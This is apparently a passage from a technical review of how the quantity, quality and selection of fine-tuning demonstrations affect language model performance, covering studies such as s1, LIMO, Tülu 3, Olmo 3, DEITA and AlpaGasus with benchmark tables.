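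Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether training on reasoning helps a model to use facts it learns later. They wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each of 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's pretraining data end. They then taught the events to the base model and to a version that had already been trained on multi-hop questions. The base model answered 37 per cent of the two-step questions and the reasoning-trained version 55 per cent. When the researchers instead put the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34 per cent and the reasoning-trained version 71 per cent.

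The earlier training contained no news from after the cutoff, so it must have helped by changing how the model uses information. But even before seeing any of the events, the reasoning-trained version answered 32 per cent of the direct questions, against 8 per cent for the base model. Some of its advantage therefore came from being better at answering questions in general. The test is also small, so differences of less than about ten points could be chance.

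### A thousand worked solutions to hard problems

In early 2025, two papers reported that about a thousand examples could produce large gains in competition mathematics. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000. Each example paired a difficult problem with a long worked solution that included trial approaches and checks of its own steps. These results seem to contradict the GSM8K curve, which was still rising at 7,500 examples.

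Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an assistant from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Ye and colleagues raised the score from 16.5 to 57.1 per cent. Muennighoff and colleagues raised it from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, and then to 56.7 per cent with a technique they call budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the stop signal and adds the word "Wait". The teams' starting scores differ by about ten points, which suggests how imprecise a 30-problem test is.

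These results depended heavily on the starting model. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture, on the same 817 examples, it scored only 10.0 per cent on AIME. They attribute the difference to Qwen2.5's pretraining, which included more and better mathematics. That is plausible, but the two models' post-training also differed. *LIMO* and *s1* both measure what a thousand further examples add to a model that has already been post-trained as an assistant, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues started from base models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the *s1* result that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights", but it does not account for the post-training the model had already received.

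The *s1* data support the idea that the examples mainly taught a way of working. An automatic grader found only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 solutions correct, and the researchers deliberately kept the wrong ones. These examples are unlikely to have taught the model much new mathematics, but they could have taught it to reason at length and check its steps.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared their model with others of about the same size trained on more worked solutions. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, most of them easier than those on the AIME, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

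| Model | Worked solutions | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

On MATH500, a thousand examples seem to be nearly enough, since using 800 times as many adds less than two points. On AIME, the same increase adds more than 22 points. MATH500 is easier and leaves little room for improvement, so the same ability can look saturated on one benchmark and far from saturated on another. These rows do not isolate the effect of data quantity, because the solutions in the s1 examples came from Google's Gemini and those in the two larger sets came from DeepSeek-R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) records that the *s1* team later switched to DeepSeek-R1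 solutions as well.

The comparison within the *s1* data is cleaner. Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They report that training on the whole pool brought no substantial gain over the chosen thousand, while a random thousand did much worse. A developer who adds examples at random should therefore see a large improvement between 1,000 and 59,000. Careful selection made performance level off with fewer examples, though the researchers first had to collect and sort the larger pool.

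Other teams continued to build larger sets. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) developed open recipes for reasoning data in *OpenThoughts*, part of a project whose datasets grew from 114,000 examples to about 1.2 million. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 114,000-example version and got 50.2 per cent on AIME, against 57.1 per cent with their own 817 examples. The larger set also covers science, coding and puzzles, so this compares a specialised set with a general one. However, training on the larger set lowered the model's score on graduate-level science questions from 48.0 to 42.9 per cent, even though the set included science. The training or testing setup may not have suited the 114,000-example set, and the comparison doesn't show how a million examples would perform.

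### Following instructions and repairing software

Two more recent curves, both extending to tens of thousands of examples, poorly fit the pattern that the earlier results might suggest, in which style stops improving early and skill keeps improving.

In *DecIF*, Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant to write instructions with detailed constraints, answer them, and discard any answer that broke a constraint. They then trained models on between 10,000 and 90,000 of these examples. On IFEval and two other tests of instruction following, scores rose, then flattened or fell. On FollowBench, where GPT-4o judges the answers, the score rose throughout. The researchers found the best balance at 30,000 examples.

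This is the reverse of the GSM8K result, where the judge gave good ratings to the model that had learned the least mathematics. Hui and colleagues suggest that larger sets lead to overfitting on rule-checked constraints, while their greater variety of situations continues to help with the more subjective side of following instructions. The judge may also have increasingly favoured the style of the answers. The GSM8K case makes that a serious concern, though less so for a test of particular constraints than for one that only compares overall quality.

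The differences are also small where exact figures exist. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's strictest IFEval score from 71.0 to 71.7 per cent and its strictest FollowBench score from 48.3 to 49.3. Still, the curves show that obeying explicit constraints, which looks like a matter of format, can keep improving beyond a few hundred examples. The Conifer curve was still rising at 5,000.

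The other study, *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), covers a much more complex skill, repairing real software. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an assistant specialised in programming, on records of how stronger models explored a code repository, edited files and ran tests until they had fixed a reported problem. They kept only successful attempts at problems that the stronger models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. As the training data grew from nothing to 60,000 samples, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 6.2 to 57.8 per cent. The improvement was roughly logarithmic and began to level off after 48,000 samples.

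So a demanding skill can also reach a plateau, but the 60,000 samples may include repeats. Song and colleagues list final sets totalling 12,567 demonstrations and trained for five passes, which makes about 63,000 samples. If the horizontal axis counts repeats, the plateau began after roughly the fourth pass over the same demonstrations and tells us little about what new ones would have added. The test also had only 500 problems, so the final score has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points, which could hide a modest rise after 48,000 samples.

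The model could still score above the plateau. When Song and colleagues let it attempt each problem eight times and had another model choose the most promising attempt, the share of problems solved rose from 57.8 to 70.2 per cent without more demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the tests, raised the score for a single attempt to 61.4 per cent.

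## From tens of thousands to a million demonstrations in open recipes

A general assistant needs all of these skills, so its developers have to decide how many examples of each to put into a single training set. Most companies publish little about that decision. When Tülu 3 came out in November 2024, none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, had released its post-training data. Lambert and colleagues released all of theirs, along with experiments measuring the effect of removing parts of it.

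### Building the Tülu 3 mix

The team first trained Llama 3.1 8B on the demonstrations from their previous release, Tülu 2, and noted where it lagged behind the best models. For each weak skill, they collected public datasets, generated new examples, and trained a specialist model on that skill alone, ignoring how it scored on others. The specialist gave them a rough upper limit for what their data could achieve on that skill. They then merged the specialist datasets and kept retraining, adding data for lagging skills and cutting down the largest datasets.

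Language models tend to repeat themselves when they write training problems. To avoid this, Lambert and colleagues included a different "persona" from a list of about 250,000, such as a machine-learning researcher, in each request to GPT-4o. This produced roughly 220,000 mathematics problems, 35,000 Python exercises and 30,000 instructions with checkable constraints.

Of the 939,344 prompts in the final mix, 334,000 are for mathematics and 142,000 for coding. Ordinary chat, safety, multilingual data, and a group of knowledge and older language tasks each have between 100,000 and 117,000. The researchers chose from a pool of 23.3 million prompts, nearly all from one collection of 22 million mathematics problems, of which they used 50,000.

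They also searched the pool for leaked test questions. A test question counted as leaked if more than half of its tokens lay in eight-token runs that also appeared in a single training prompt. If more than 2 per cent of a test's questions overlapped with a dataset, they dropped the dataset, or only the matching examples if dropping all of it would have hurt the model. NuminaMath-TIR, a public mathematics collection, lost 11.3 per cent of its examples this way. Scores fell slightly after each round of cleaning, which suggests that some of the earlier gains from adding data came from leaked questions. Any curve drawn with unchecked public data could be inflated in the same way.

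Compared with the Tülu 2 data, the new mix raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 48.3 to 60.1, but the gains were uneven. Scores rose from 42.3 to 72.8 on IFEval, the test of checkable constraints, and from 14.0 to 31.5 on the competition problems in MATH. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose only from 61.8 to 62.1.

### Smaller samples of the same mix

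Since the two mixes differ in content as well as size, that comparison does not show the effect of quantity. Lambert and colleagues therefore trained models on smaller samples of the final mix, with each dataset's share unchanged. The average score kept rising up to the full mix, and the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, rose strongly. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell as the data grew. The researchers do not explain why. In a separate experiment, removing the persona data raised the TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 48.9, so those synthetic examples may be partly responsible, though this was a single run.

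Each model made two passes over its data, so models trained on larger samples also received more updates. The extra updates are unlikely to explain the whole rise, because training for more than two passes on the Tülu 2 mix did not improve the average score. The team stopped at 940,000 demonstrations because they had set other prompts aside for preference training, and the curve does not show where the improvement would have ended.

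### Removing one kind of data at a time

The same researchers also retrained the 8B model with individual parts of the mix removed. The table shows the three removals outside safety, with the test most relevant to each part. The example counts are based on the assumption that each run left out every dataset listed under that part's heading.

| Data removed | Examples removed | Most affected test | With the data | Without it | Change in overall average |
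|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | GSM8K | 76.2 | 64.1 | −1.9 |
| Persona data | 284,919 | IFEval | 72.8 | 53.6 | −1.5 |
| WildChat | 100,000 | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 7.5 | −1.2 |

WildChat consists of real users' conversations with GPT models. Removing it lowered the overall score the most per example removed, and slightly lowered most of the other scores.

Five runs on the full mix, differing only in random seed, had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, so the drops in the last column are too large to be chance. The drops may be overstated by up to 0.3 points, because the full-mix score in the comparison matches the best of the five runs. Scores varied much more between seeds at 70B, so one run would not have been enough to detect a drop of this size.

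The 19-point fall on IFEval probably comes almost entirely from the 30,000 constraint examples, which make up about 3 per cent of the mix. Lambert and colleagues designed them around the same 25 constraint types that IFEval tests, so the result shows how quickly a model learns specific constraints but is weaker evidence of how well it follows instructions in general.

The mathematics results are more surprising. Most of the persona data consists of mathematics problems, and Lambert and colleagues write that removing it lowered GSM8K, but their own table shows a small rise, from 76.2 to 76.8. MATH fell by 1.4 points. The mix without persona data still had 114,000 mathematics examples from two public collections. These were evidently enough for nearly all of the gain on GSM8K, and adding 220,000 synthetic problems did little more. This fits with the rising GSM8K curve in the sampling experiment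 if the two public collections produced most of the gain, since a smaller sample of the whole mix would also have contained fewer of their examples.

### A million synthetic instructions

A larger dataset of one general kind makes the effect of quantity alone easier to see. In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SynthQuestions from web documents. For each document, a Llama 3 assistant described a possible reader and why they might need help, then wrote the request that reader would make. For a document on thyroid biopsies, for instance, it wrote a medical researcher's question about how to design a diagnostic tool. The team scored the requests for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and kept the highest-scoring million across a wide range of topics.

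Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on random samples of 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 examples and on the full million. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose throughout, from 15.6 per cent with 100,000 examples to 19.2 per cent with the full set, or 18.9 per cent after a correction for answer length. This is a gain of about one point per doubling of the data. Each score has a standard error of a little over one point, so the overall gain is about twice what chance would typically produce. On Qwen2.5-7B, the raw win rate was 16.0 per cent at both 100,000 and 400,000 examples, with a dip to 14.6 per cent in between.

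The length correction matters because models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found this with their GPT judge in *Olmo 3*. SynthQuestions averages 802 tokens per turn, against 346 for OpenHermes, another synthetic set of a million examples. When Llama 3 8B is trained on each full set, SynthQuestions leads OpenHermes by 12.9 points in raw win rate and by 8.9 after the correction. When Qwen2.5-14B is trained on 100,000 examples from each, SynthQuestions leads by 9.0 points before the correction and trails by 0.6 after it. Length therefore explains some of the advantage in the first comparison and all of it in the second.

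Answer length is a weaker explanation for the rise from 100,000 to a million examples. The smaller sets were random samples of the full one, so their answers should have had the same average length. Length could still have contributed if the models needed many examples to learn to write such long answers, just as Gudibande and colleagues' models kept learning when to use lists. But on Qwen2.5-7B the length-corrected score rose slightly, from 17.3 to 18.2 per cent, while the raw score did not change. A growing preference for long answers would have raised the raw score relative to the corrected one. The correction does not account for headings, lists or a confident tone, any of which the larger sets might have taught more thoroughly.

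Two smaller experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that the content of the training data matters more than its size. Llama 3 8B scored 16.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after training on only 29,000 requests from real people, chosen for difficulty. In the other experiment, they still used 100,000 synthetic examples but left out the additional mathematics and programming documents. The AlpacaEval 2 score barely changed, at 15.5 per cent, while the GSM8K score fell from 58.3 to 50.3.

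### From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models, OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes two versions of the mix, one with 939,104 prompts for the 7B and 13B models and one with 866,138 for the 1B model and the largest model, the 32B. For the smaller version, the developers had a model answer each synthetic mathematics problem five times and kept only problems where a majority of the answers agreed, to avoid training on wrong solutions. They also removed prompts that mentioned a knowledge cutoff date, because these had led models to invent such dates.

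The developers also tried leaving out all the multilingual data, since OLMo 2 was not meant for multilingual use. The average score fell by about half a point, and they concluded that removing seemingly irrelevant parts would not easily improve the mix. But three 7B runs with identical settings differed by 0.4 points, so the drop is close to noise.

By this stage the distinction between base training and post-training had become less clear. Before any post-training, OLMo 2 went through "mid-training", a short final phase of pretraining on selected text. For the 7B model, this text included about 8 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of older language tasks written as instructions with answers. That is more than ten thousand times as much text as in the LIMA dataset. In one trial, adding about 200 million tokens of mathematics and related data to this phase raised the score on 200 GSM8K questions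 from 28.5 to 63.5 per cent. The added data included problems written with the persona method also used for Tülu 3. A base model trained in this way has less to learn from later demonstrations of mathematics.

Olmo 3 followed in late 2025 with more than twice as many demonstrations. Ettinger and colleagues built a set of 2.27 million examples for Olmo 3 Think 7B, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and one of 2.15 million for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. Many prompts appear more than once in the Think set, and the datasets that repeat them supply 62 per cent of its examples. Its 753,000 mathematics examples include up to 16 solutions to each problem, so they may cover only about 50,000 different problems.

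To choose the Instruct data, they took 100,000 examples from an updated version of the OLMo 2 mix and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. The table shows four of these trials, all on an OLMo 2 model.

| Data added | Average (29.0 before) | Targeted test | Largest fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions | 30.7 | IFEval, 61.7 to 74.1 | HumanEval+, 23.2 to 14.6 |
| Mathematics | 29.3 | MATH, 6.6 to 14.2 | IFEval, 61.7 to 54.0 |
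| Code | 28.7 | HumanEval+, 23.2 to 26.8 | IFEval, 61.7 to 57.3 |
| WildChat | 30.9 | AlpacaEval 2, 5.8 to 19.2 | IFEval, 61.7 to 59.7 |

In every case the extra data improved the skill it was meant for. Other skills got worse, so the average moved by less than two points even when the dataset doubled. Adding safety data lowered the average by two points. Data meant for one skill sometimes had unexpected effects on another. For example, the precise instructions raised GSM8K from 30.1 to 42.2, more than the mathematics data did. These are probably single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. The 13-point rise on AlpacaEval 2 from WildChat is far too large to be noise, and it is about four times what Zhu and colleagues gained by adding 900,000 examples to 100,000 of the same kind.

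More demonstrations can also make a model clearly worse. Ettinger and colleagues took a 7B Olmo Think model that had finished SFT and trained it further on answers from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger reasoning model from Alibaba. Qwen3 averaged 83.2 on their tests and the Olmo model 70.3. After the extra training, the Olmo model's average fell to 64.5, and it scored lower on all ten tests. The team suggest that the new answers were worse than those the model had already learned from, and that it was close to saturation on learning by imitation. Saturation would explain a flat score better than a drop of about six points. The new data also used a different selection of prompts, which may have pulled the model away from the long reasoning it had learned. The answers were still useful in preference training, where the researchers paired them with much worse ones.

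By contrast, demonstrations made for one kind of model helped another. Training the Instruct model from the Think model instead of the base model raised its average score from 44.5 to 47.8. Mathematics, coding and instruction following all improved, but AlpacaEval 2 hardly changed. The final 7B Instruct model therefore learned from about 4.4 million demonstrations in total, nearly five times as many as Tülu 3, although many prompts appear in both the Think and Instruct training sets.

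### Where the additional examples went

The published lists of sources make it possible to compare the Tülu 3 mix with the Olmo 3 Instruct mix skill by skill.

| Kind of demonstration | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 116,872 | 309,607 |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 136,833 |
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 269,937 |
| Coding | 142,275 | 328,614 |
| Safety | 110,983 | 110,295 |
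| Multilingual | 100,000 | 99,987 |
| Older language tasks, scientific papers and tables | 104,982 | 99,538 |
| Science questions | 0 | 99,268 |
| Puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 0 | 470,454 |
| Tool use | 0 | 227,579 |
| Total | 939,344 | 2,152,112 |

About two thirds of the 1.2 million additional examples are in the three categories for which Tülu 3 had no separate sets. Most of the rest are for chat, coding and precise instructions. The safety and multilingual sets stayed almost the same size, and the mathematics set shrank by a fifth. The total grew mainly because the developers wanted the assistant to handle more kinds of tasks.

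Ettinger and colleagues collected 228,000 demonstrations of tool use, in which models search the web, look up scientific papers and call simulated software. The simulated part alone includes about 42,600 different functions. They could not compare the results with OLMo 2, which does not support tool use. The older averages do not include a test of it either, so on a curve of those averages these useful demonstrations could look like wasted data.

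The team's method of choosing datasets also favours large mixes. For the Think model, they found that each dataset they tried generally helped on at least one test, so they included at least part of every one. Sometimes the evidence for inclusion was weak. Replacing the original code examples with a set released by Nvidia lowered the average from 39.2 to 34.5 and improved only one of nine scores, by two points, yet the final mix contains 114,000 of the Nvidia examples. With nine tests and run-to-run variation, almost any dataset will improve at least one score by chance. Some of the growth from one million to two million therefore reflects a lenient rule for inclusion, and a careful search might find a smaller mix that covers the same skills.

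## When a smaller dataset beats a larger one

Since 2023, several teams have written programs that choose a small part of a large pool of demonstrations. In some cases, a model trained on that part outperforms one trained on the whole pool. The usual explanation is that the chosen examples have higher "quality", but the word covers at least four different properties.

### Four meanings of quality

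Individual examples vary in correctness (whether the answer is right and responds to the prompt), in the length and detail of the answer, and in the difficulty of the prompt, such as how many constraints or reasoning steps it involves. Diversity is a property of the whole set. A thousand excellent answers to nearly identical prompts make a poor training set, but scoring each example separately would not show this.

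An answer can have some of these properties and lack others, since a long answer may be wrong and a correct one may be trivial. Experiments also tend to change several properties at once. LIMA's quality filter, for instance, removed short answers as well as poorly rated ones.

### How selection works: AlpaGasus and DEITA

A full selection method gives every example a score, removes near-duplicates, and keeps the highest-scoring examples up to a chosen number. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used only the scoring step, applying it to Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 examples that includes many wrong or irrelevant answers. ChatGPT graded each answer's accuracy from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the 9,229 examples graded 4.5 or higher.

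The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B on these examples with Alpaca's training settings. GPT-4 compared the resulting AlpaGasus models with the original Alpaca models on 730 prompts from four test sets, and AlpaGasus did better on all four at both sizes. Three human judges compared the 13B models on 160 prompts, and by majority vote AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. AlpaGasus also beat a model trained on 9,000 random Alpaca examples, so the gain came from the choice of examples and not just from having fewer of them.

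The gain is less clearly due to correctness. With a cut-off of 4.0, the filter kept 39,000 examples, and the resulting model beat the original Alpaca on only two of the four test sets. Most of the improvement therefore came from also removing about 30,000 examples graded 4, which ChatGPT had judged fairly accurate.

The filter also had drawbacks. The 7B model scored 38.8 per cent on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with the filtered data and 40.9 per cent with the full set. Because the filter judged each example separately, it could not keep the skills in balance. It retained only 85 of the 718 coding examples, a smaller share than for the pool as a whole, and AlpaGasus showed no advantage in coding.

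Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, added prompt difficulty and diversity in a method called DEITA. Their main pool held 300,000 demonstrations from the training sets of strong open assistants. The method has four steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrites each of 2,000 Alpaca prompts five times, making it harder each time, and then grades the six versions side by side. When it grades prompts one at a time, it gives most of them similar scores.
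2. LLaMA 7B learns to predict these grades, so that a small model can score the whole pool cheaply. A second scorer, built in the same way, grades the answers.
3. The program multiplies the two scores and sorts the pool by the result. A hard prompt with a poor answer (5 × 2 = 10) therefore ranks below a fairly hard one with a good answer (4 × 4 = 16).
4. Starting at the top, the program compares each example with those already chosen, using vectors from LLaMA 13B that represent the meaning of the text. It skips any example that is too similar to a chosen one, and stops at 6,000 or 10,000.

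Liu and colleagues also tested single properties by choosing 6,000 examples from the main pool and from a noisier pool of 100,000. The table gives LLaMA 13B's MT-Bench scores, out of 10, after training on each selection.

| Rule for choosing 6,000 examples | Main pool | Noisier pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Best answers, by the trained scorer | 6.19 | 5.67 |
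| Hardest prompts, by the trained scorer | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Answers the base model finds least predictable | 4.06 | 1.89 |

Selecting examples by answer quality helped more in the noisier pool, which had more bad examples to avoid. In that pool, taking the longest answers worked as well as using the trained scorer. Choosing the least predictable answers did badly because they are typically very short. In a separate test, removing near-duplicates raised the score from 5.82 to 6.17 on the main pool and from 4.34 to 4.68 on the noisier one. The two random baselines for the noisier pool, 4.93 and 4.34, differ by more than many of the gains, so small differences between rules may be noise.

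On the main pool, the full method scored 6.46. Liu and colleagues report that 3,000 examples chosen this way matched all 300,000, and that as they chose more, the score rose and then fell. They conclude that the pool contained only a limited amount of good data. But the method takes the best examples first, so each larger selection adds lower-ranked ones. The fall suggests that these lower-ranked examples made the model worse, but it does not show what adding more examples as good as the first 3,000 would have done. The score was still rising between 6,000 and 10,000 examples on all three base models they tried.

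The advantage also depended on the test. With LLaMA 13B as the base model, training on 10,000 DEITA examples gave a score of 6.60 on MT-Bench, against 6.39 for Vicuna, an assistant trained on 125,000 conversations. But Vicuna led on AlpacaEval, by 82.1 per cent to 78.0. DEITA adds up the difficulty scores of all the turns in a conversation, so it ranks long conversations higher. This may have helped the model answer MT-Bench's follow-up questions.

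### Choosing the longest answers

Choosing examples by length may work well enough to make an elaborate scorer unnecessary. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave most of these 3.5 out of 5, too low to pass the AlpaGasus filter. Yet GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a LIMA-trained model in 46.3 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the LIMA-trained model's in 28.3 per cent. The model also beat versions trained on all of Alpaca and on the 1,000 highest-graded Alpaca examples.

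Judges tend to favour long answers, so the researchers checked whether length explained the results. The model trained on long examples gave answers about as long as those of the LIMA-trained model, so length cannot explain its win over that model. The researchers also stopped the other Alpaca models from ending an answer before 150 tokens, and GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on long examples. This check is weaker because forcing a model to continue may only add padding. Human judges, told to ignore length, preferred the model trained on long examples to the full-Alpaca model in 71 per cent of 425 judgements.

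Choosing the longest examples did not always give the best score. Llama 2 13B scored 5.6 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on LIMA's examples, against 4.8 per cent when trained on the longest Alpaca answers. When the researchers drew on Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 more complex prompts, the 1,000 highest-graded examples gave a score of 4.3 per cent and the 1,000 longest gave 4.1 per cent. These small differences suggest that selecting by length works about as well as more expensive methods.

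The content of the answers still matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers, improving their structure and level of detail. After training on the rewritten answers, Llama 2 7B's win rate rose from 3.2 to 6.0 per cent, although its own answers became slightly shorter. The prompts and the number of examples stayed the same, so the gain came from the better-written answers alone.

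### Random choice from large pools

AlpaGasus and DEITA chose from at most 300,000 examples, while many developers now have millions. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six selection methods on OpenHermes, which has a million examples, and on 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. These methods either need no model or use one to score data without help from a stronger model, so the test excluded AlpaGasus and DEITA, which rely on ChatGPT.

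The researchers used each method to select 10,000 examples, and also drew five random samples of 10,000. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. For the length column, they grouped the examples by topic, then selected by length within each group.

| Pool and base model | Five random draws | Best of six methods | Chosen by length | All data |
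|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 51.6–54.0 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | 57.0–59.3 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 52.8–54.4 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 7B | 58.5–59.6 | 60.5 | 58.6 | 61.7 |

The best of the six methods never beat the highest-scoring random draw by more than a point, and several methods did worse than the lowest-scoring one. Choosing data by length helped Llama 3 but not Qwen2. Xia and colleagues also found no statistically significant advantage for any method. That test is weaker evidence than the spread between random draws, because it compares scores across very different benchmarks and could easily miss a gain of one or two points.

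Training on the full dataset beat every random draw of 10,000 examples in all four rows of the table, by 1.2 to 4.2 points over the average draw. The table therefore does not show that 10,000 examples are enough, despite the paper's subtitle, "Random Selection is Almost All You Need". The largest gain came from OpenHermes on Llama 3, where accuracy on GSM8K rose from an average of 57 per cent to 73. Every model was trained for three passes over its data, so training on the full dataset also meant more updates, which may explain some of the gain.

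Xia and colleagues argue that diversity matters more than quality at this scale, and that random selection works because it keeps the pool's natural variety. When they made four of the scoring methods choose from every topic group, six of the eight average scores improved. Even then, no method beat the average random draw, so adding diversity only offset the losses caused by scoring.

Random choice can be beaten, however. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven selection approaches on a pool of 5.8 million examples from the sources behind Tülu 2. Four of them gave worse results when choosing 10,000 examples from this pool than from a pool of 200,000. A likely reason is that a larger pool contains more odd examples that an imperfect score rates too highly, and these fill the top of the list, much as in overoptimization.

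One method, RDS+, improved with the larger pool. It starts with sample questions and answers for each skill the developer wants, and finds the training examples whose internal representations in the model are most similar to those of the samples. It picks matches for each sample in turn, so that no skill dominates. Trained on 326,000 examples chosen this way, Llama 2 7B averaged 50.9 across seven tests, compared with 47.5 for a random choice balanced across sources. That was about as good as training on the whole pool, and choosing more than a million examples did better.

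The sample questions closely resembled the test questions, which gave RDS+ an advantage over random choice. Ivison and colleagues therefore tried samples from Arena-Hard, a separate set of difficult user requests. This worked nearly as well on the Tülu 2 pool, with an average of 50.4. On the Tülu 3 pool, the average was 67.3, against 74.7 for balanced random choice and 76.1 with test-like samples. A developer who can specify the skills in advance may gain a lot from selection, but selection based on a poor specification can give worse results than random choice.

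### Coverage and depth

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested DEITA at larger sizes in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*. They selected between 10,000 and 500,000 examples from a pool of about 2 million (1,994,253 by their count, though they mention 3 million in one passage). They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on each selection and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

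When examples were selected at random, scores kept rising as the dataset grew to 500,000 examples. DEITA's lead over random selection shrank as the datasets grew, and in some cases DEITA scored lower. DEITA was the only earlier method tested, so the result does not prove that all earlier methods fail at this scale, but it agrees with Xia and colleagues' findings on other methods.

Wu and colleagues explain the reversal with two measurements. For coverage, they placed every example on a two-dimensional map by meaning, divided the map into a grid and counted the occupied squares. For depth, they measured how much a little fine-tuning lowered the model's loss per token of the answer and multiplied that by the number of skills the example required. They used loss per token so that answers wouldn't seem more informative just because they were longer. DEITA's selections covered less of the map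 than random ones and had no greater depth.

Across 36 training sets of 20,000 examples each, the two measures explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in loss on held-out demonstrations. But the held-out demonstrations came from the same pool as the training sets, so a model trained on a set that covers more of the pool should predict them better almost by definition.

The stronger evidence comes from training on sets chosen for both properties. The researchers divided the map into as many squares as they wanted examples and took the deepest example from each. Training on these sets gave better results than training on sets chosen by DEITA or at random, at every size. They also compared the method with random choice on a pool of 650,000 mathematics examples, using Qwen-Math-7B. The table shows accuracy on the competition problems in MATH.

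| Examples chosen | Random | Coverage and depth |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 56.4% | 62.2% |
| 50,000 | 59.1% | 63.6% |
| 100,000 | 58.6% | 64.9% |

The random sets stopped helping at 50,000 examples, while the selected sets were still improving at 100,000. A developer who had tried only the random sets might have concluded that the model had learned all it could from demonstrations of this kind.

### Redundancy

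A tenth of a dataset can do as well as the whole if it covers the same patterns. Suppose a pool of 52,000 examples contains 5,200 useful patterns, such as ways of structuring a comparison or solving a type of problem, and each pattern appears ten times. Selecting one example of each pattern would cover all 5,200 with a tenth of the pool. A random tenth misses a given pattern with probability 0.9^10, or 35 per cent, so it contains about 3,390 of them.

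| Training set | Examples | Distinct patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 52,000 | 5,200 |
| One example of each pattern | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Random tenth | 5,200 | about 3,390 |
| Random half | 26,000 | about 5,195 |
| Whole pool plus ten more examples of each pattern | 104,000 | 5,200 |
| One example of each old pattern and of 5,200 new ones | 10,400 | 10,400 |

A well-chosen tenth of the pool contains every pattern, about 50 per cent more than a random tenth. A random half contains nearly all of them, so careful selection has almost no advantage at that size. This would explain why DEITA's lead shrank as the sample grew, but for DEITA to fall behind, its scoring must also have excluded some kinds of example altogether.

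Adding 5,200 examples of new patterns doubles the number of patterns, while adding another 52,000 examples of the old ones leaves it unchanged. If each doubling raised the score by four points, the smaller addition would add four points and the larger one none. Preference data can behave the same way. Lambert and colleagues formed more comparisons from the same prompts and saw almost no improvement.

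In real pools, some patterns appear thousands of times and others only once, and a random tenth of the pool has only a 10 per cent chance of including a pattern that appears once. A model may also need several examples of a pattern to learn it reliably. Many of the extra examples in a pool like Alpaca are wrong, so removing them can improve a model as well as save computation. Meta similarly set aside third-party demonstrations for Llama 2 in favour of fewer, better ones.

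"Less is more" results therefore compare a small, clean set with a large one that is noisy or repetitive, and do not show that enlarging a clean set brings no gain. When Chen and colleagues trained models on 3,000, 6,000 and all 9,229 of their filtered examples, the largest set did best on all four test sets, although about 6,000 examples were enough to match the original 52,002. They also filtered a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4, which had fewer errors to remove. Training on the 13,721 examples they kept gave results comparable to training on the full set, and did better on only two of the four test sets.

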